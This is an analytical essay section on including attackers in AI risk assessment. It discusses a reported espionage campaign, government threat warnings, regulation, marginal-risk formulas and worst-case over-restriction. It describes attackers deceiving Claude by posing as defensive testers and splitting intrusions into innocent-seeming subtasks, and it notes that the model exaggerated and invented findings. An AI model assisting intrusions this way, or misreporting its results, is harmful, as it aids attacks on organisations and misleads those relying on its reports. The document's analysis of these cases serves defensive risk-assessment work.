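A risk assessment must include attackers because they already exist. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic attributes the campaign to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

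The attackers told Claude they worked for security companies and were running defensive tests. Their software divided each intrusion into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own, gave them to several copies of the model and combined the results. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as using stolen passwords. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing what it had found. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second.

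The group did this without an exotic jailbreak or new hacking tools, mostly using open-source security software. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results themselves.

Many specialists doubted parts of this account. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quotes Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen. She found the 90% figure hard to accept and thought the operation looked more like advanced automation under human direction. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details plausible but probably overstated. Both still thought AI was making such attacks easier.

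In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, critics also fault Anthropic for publishing none of the technical traces that security companies normally release so others can check whether the same attackers have visited their networks. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta itself published open models, so neither company was neutral. The Stack also notes that the security company Volexity had already reported, with technical traces, that a group it linked to China was probably using language models.

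For a risk assessment, how the attackers got help matters more than the disputed percentage. They lied about their purpose and hid the overall plan, and a sample of ordinary requests would not have shown how well the deception worked.

### Reports from 2026

Anthropic has since published a broader count, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share that the researchers rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They included only accounts with enough recorded detail, so the percentages may not hold for all banned accounts, and the count excludes attackers whom Anthropic never noticed.

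Guru and colleagues deliberately add up separate scores instead of multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact. If someone has built working malware but has no known victim yet, the impact is zero, so multiplying would give a score of zero when a warning would be most useful. Their total ranks cases for investigators and does not estimate the probability of an attack.

Governments reported more attacks in the autumn. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In the United States, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned on 5 December of campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. (An executive order requires US agencies to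 call AI "super intelligence".) Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

These warnings contain few numbers. The FBI did not name the targeted agencies or announce any arrests, and "numerous" could mean ten or a thousand. Three weeks before the NCSC reported its marked rise, Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) noted that experts had seen a surge in newly discovered software flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation. The two statements describe different things, but together they suggest that the increase was recent and that officials were still working out its size.

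Much of this activity also involved no attack on a model. The NCSC attributes the falling cost of cyberattacks to ready-made hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Someone running an open model that doesn't refuse requests has no safeguard to defeat. The autumn reports are therefore good evidence that people want to misuse AI, but weaker evidence of how often they break a developer's safeguards to do it.

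### What official frameworks ask for

NIST published a general framework for managing AI risks in 2023. According to Qi and colleagues, it treats safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. It refers readers to fields such as transport and healthcare for safety, and to NIST's cybersecurity framework for security. The later taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers attackers in much more detail, but it is a guide to vocabulary and methods and does not set a test that a system has to pass.

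Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour, and lists poisoned training data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act's voluntary Code of Practice adds that safeguards should withstand adversarial pressure, including jailbreaking. Neither Article 15 nor Article 55 sets a maximum attack success rate or a minimum cost of attack. The Act's numerical threshold for deciding which general-purpose models face the stricter duties is based on the amount of computation used in training.

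A single number would be hard to defend because results depend so much on the test. Regulators could instead require developers to state which attackers they tested against, what budget those attackers had, and what the results were.

Qi and colleagues conclude from US regulation of medical devices that a general duty to manage risk was not enough to deal with attackers. Manufacturers already had to manage safety risks when the Food and Drug Administration issued separate guidance on cybersecurity in 2014, and Congress passed a law on the subject in 2022. Research funders have also separated safety from defence against attackers. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excludes work on defending them against adversaries.

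Legal liability may also weaken the incentive to prepare for attacks. Under US law, a company that released a model without safeguards could be liable for the resulting harm. If users bypassed reasonable safeguards, a court might decide that their actions broke the causal link between the company and the harm. Nobody has settled what counts as reasonable, and a developer can point out that no reliable defence against jailbreaks exists.

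### Harm depends on more than the model

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that testing models is the wrong way to assess most kinds of misuse. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a link to a harmful page. The model that writes the email has no access to the page, so the only way to make it refuse phishing is to make it refuse to write emails. They recommend putting most defences where the damage happens, such as in email scanners and lists of malicious sites. They make exceptions for content that is harmful in itself, such as sexual images of children.

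The espionage campaign supports much of this argument. Claude received technical tasks that looked legitimate, and Anthropic detected the campaign through its sustained activity, not through any single request. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that reviewing an account's history would be easier than judging each query, because the history provides more information.

However, this argument is about where to defend, and it gives no reason to leave attackers out. It means *H* should measure the harm from a whole system in use, including defences such as email scanners, account checks and a laboratory's controls on materials. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "downstream" safety, which engineers judge in a particular setting such as a self-driving car on certain roads, from "upstream" safety, which developers judge for the model alone. An agent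 with access to a company's email needs downstream safety even if its model refuses harmful requests very reliably.

The model still matters in some cases. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket claims either way don't help. For instance, a developer can't rely on email scanners to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, and the model's refusal may be one of the few obstacles the developer controls.

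Narayanan and Kapoor would also have red-teaming done by outsiders, who have less reason than developers to avoid finding dangerous uses. A developer that finds one it can't prevent has to release the model knowing about it, so it may prefer not to look.

### Help that attackers could get elsewhere

Another objection is that a model often repeats what is already on the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor say this of information about pathogens, and point out that a would-be terrorist would still need a laboratory, materials and practical skill. They recommend assessing marginal risk, the harm that a model adds to what people could do without it. For an attacker with budget *B*, this is

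max<sub>*a* ∈ *A*₁, *c*(*a*) ≤ *B*</sub> *H*(*a*) − max<sub>*a* ∈ *A*₀, *c*(*a*) ≤ *B*</sub> *H*(*a*),

where *A*₁ contains every plan available with the model and *A*₀ contains those available without it. If a search engine would serve the attacker equally well, the difference is zero.

An assessor who ignores what attackers could learn elsewhere will exaggerate the danger a model adds. But even when the same information is available elsewhere, the model may add danger by reducing the work an attack takes. Suppose a break-in takes 500 hours of work without AI and 50 hours with it. A criminal with 100 hours to spare can carry out the attack only with the model's help, even though the model reveals nothing secret.

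The NCSC's findings fit this pattern. It said that the attackers' AI tools could do nothing that typical attackers couldn't, and that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also said the tools were faster, more thorough and cheap to run on a large scale. The formula above understates the effect of scale because it covers only one attack at a time. If each attack takes a tenth of the work, the same criminal can carry out ten times as many.

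The risk that open models add also depends on the type of misuse. Using a framework for marginal risk, Narayanan and Kapoor's collaborators found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk in fake intimate images. The software finding predates models that can carry out most of an intrusion, so it needs updating.

### Honest users and open models

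Planning for the worst case can lead to absurd restrictions. Almost any chemistry lesson might help a poisoner, and a company that blocked everything an imaginary attacker could use would have no product. The budget in the formula helps prevent this by limiting the assessment to attacks that someone realistically has the resources to carry out. An assessor can also reserve the worst-case test for severe harms and use averages for minor ones, such as rude poems and homework cheating.

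Even a risk assessment that includes attackers provides only an estimate. A government may accept a risk because the defence would burden too many nurses, programmers or students, but it can make that decision openly only if it knows how large the risk is.

A harder objection is that safeguards on closed models may only divert criminals to capable open-weight models, whose refusals they can remove. This is largely correct for any task that an open model does equally well, as in the two-route example. For those tasks, defenders should concentrate on protecting the targets, for example by repairing software flaws.

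The objection fails where closed models are clearly better. Attackers seem to value the difference, since they steal keys and buy access from illegal resellers. One criminal group described in Anthropic's September review tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation. This may be because their safeguards worked, attackers found weaker models sufficient, or some misuse went undetected.

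Open models also make no difference to most prompt injections. A thief who wants the files of someone using Microsoft's Copilot has to manipulate that person's Copilot and can't use another model instead. Protecting the assistant is therefore still useful, no matter how many unprotected models people can download.

### What attacks leave out

An assessment that considered only attackers would miss much of the harm. People rely on wrong medical answers, lawyers have cited court cases that ChatGPT invented, and biased systems treat applicants unfairly without anyone trying to make them. Qi and colleagues also list agents that reach a goal in an unintended way, such as a robot that is supposed to clean up a mess but instead switches off its camera so it can't see one.

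The worst-case formula misses such failures because it leaves out how often they happen. If a chatbot gives 100 million medical answers a year and one in 10,000 causes $1,000 of harm, the harm totals $10 million a year. The worst single answer may look minor next to a cyberattack, but fixing the common error could prevent more damage.

Concentrating on attackers can also lead a developer to reject simple measures that help everyone else. A warning to check a dose with a pharmacist won't stop a poisoner, and a determined attacker can get past a basic filter, but the warning and the filter may still prevent accidents among people who mean no harm.
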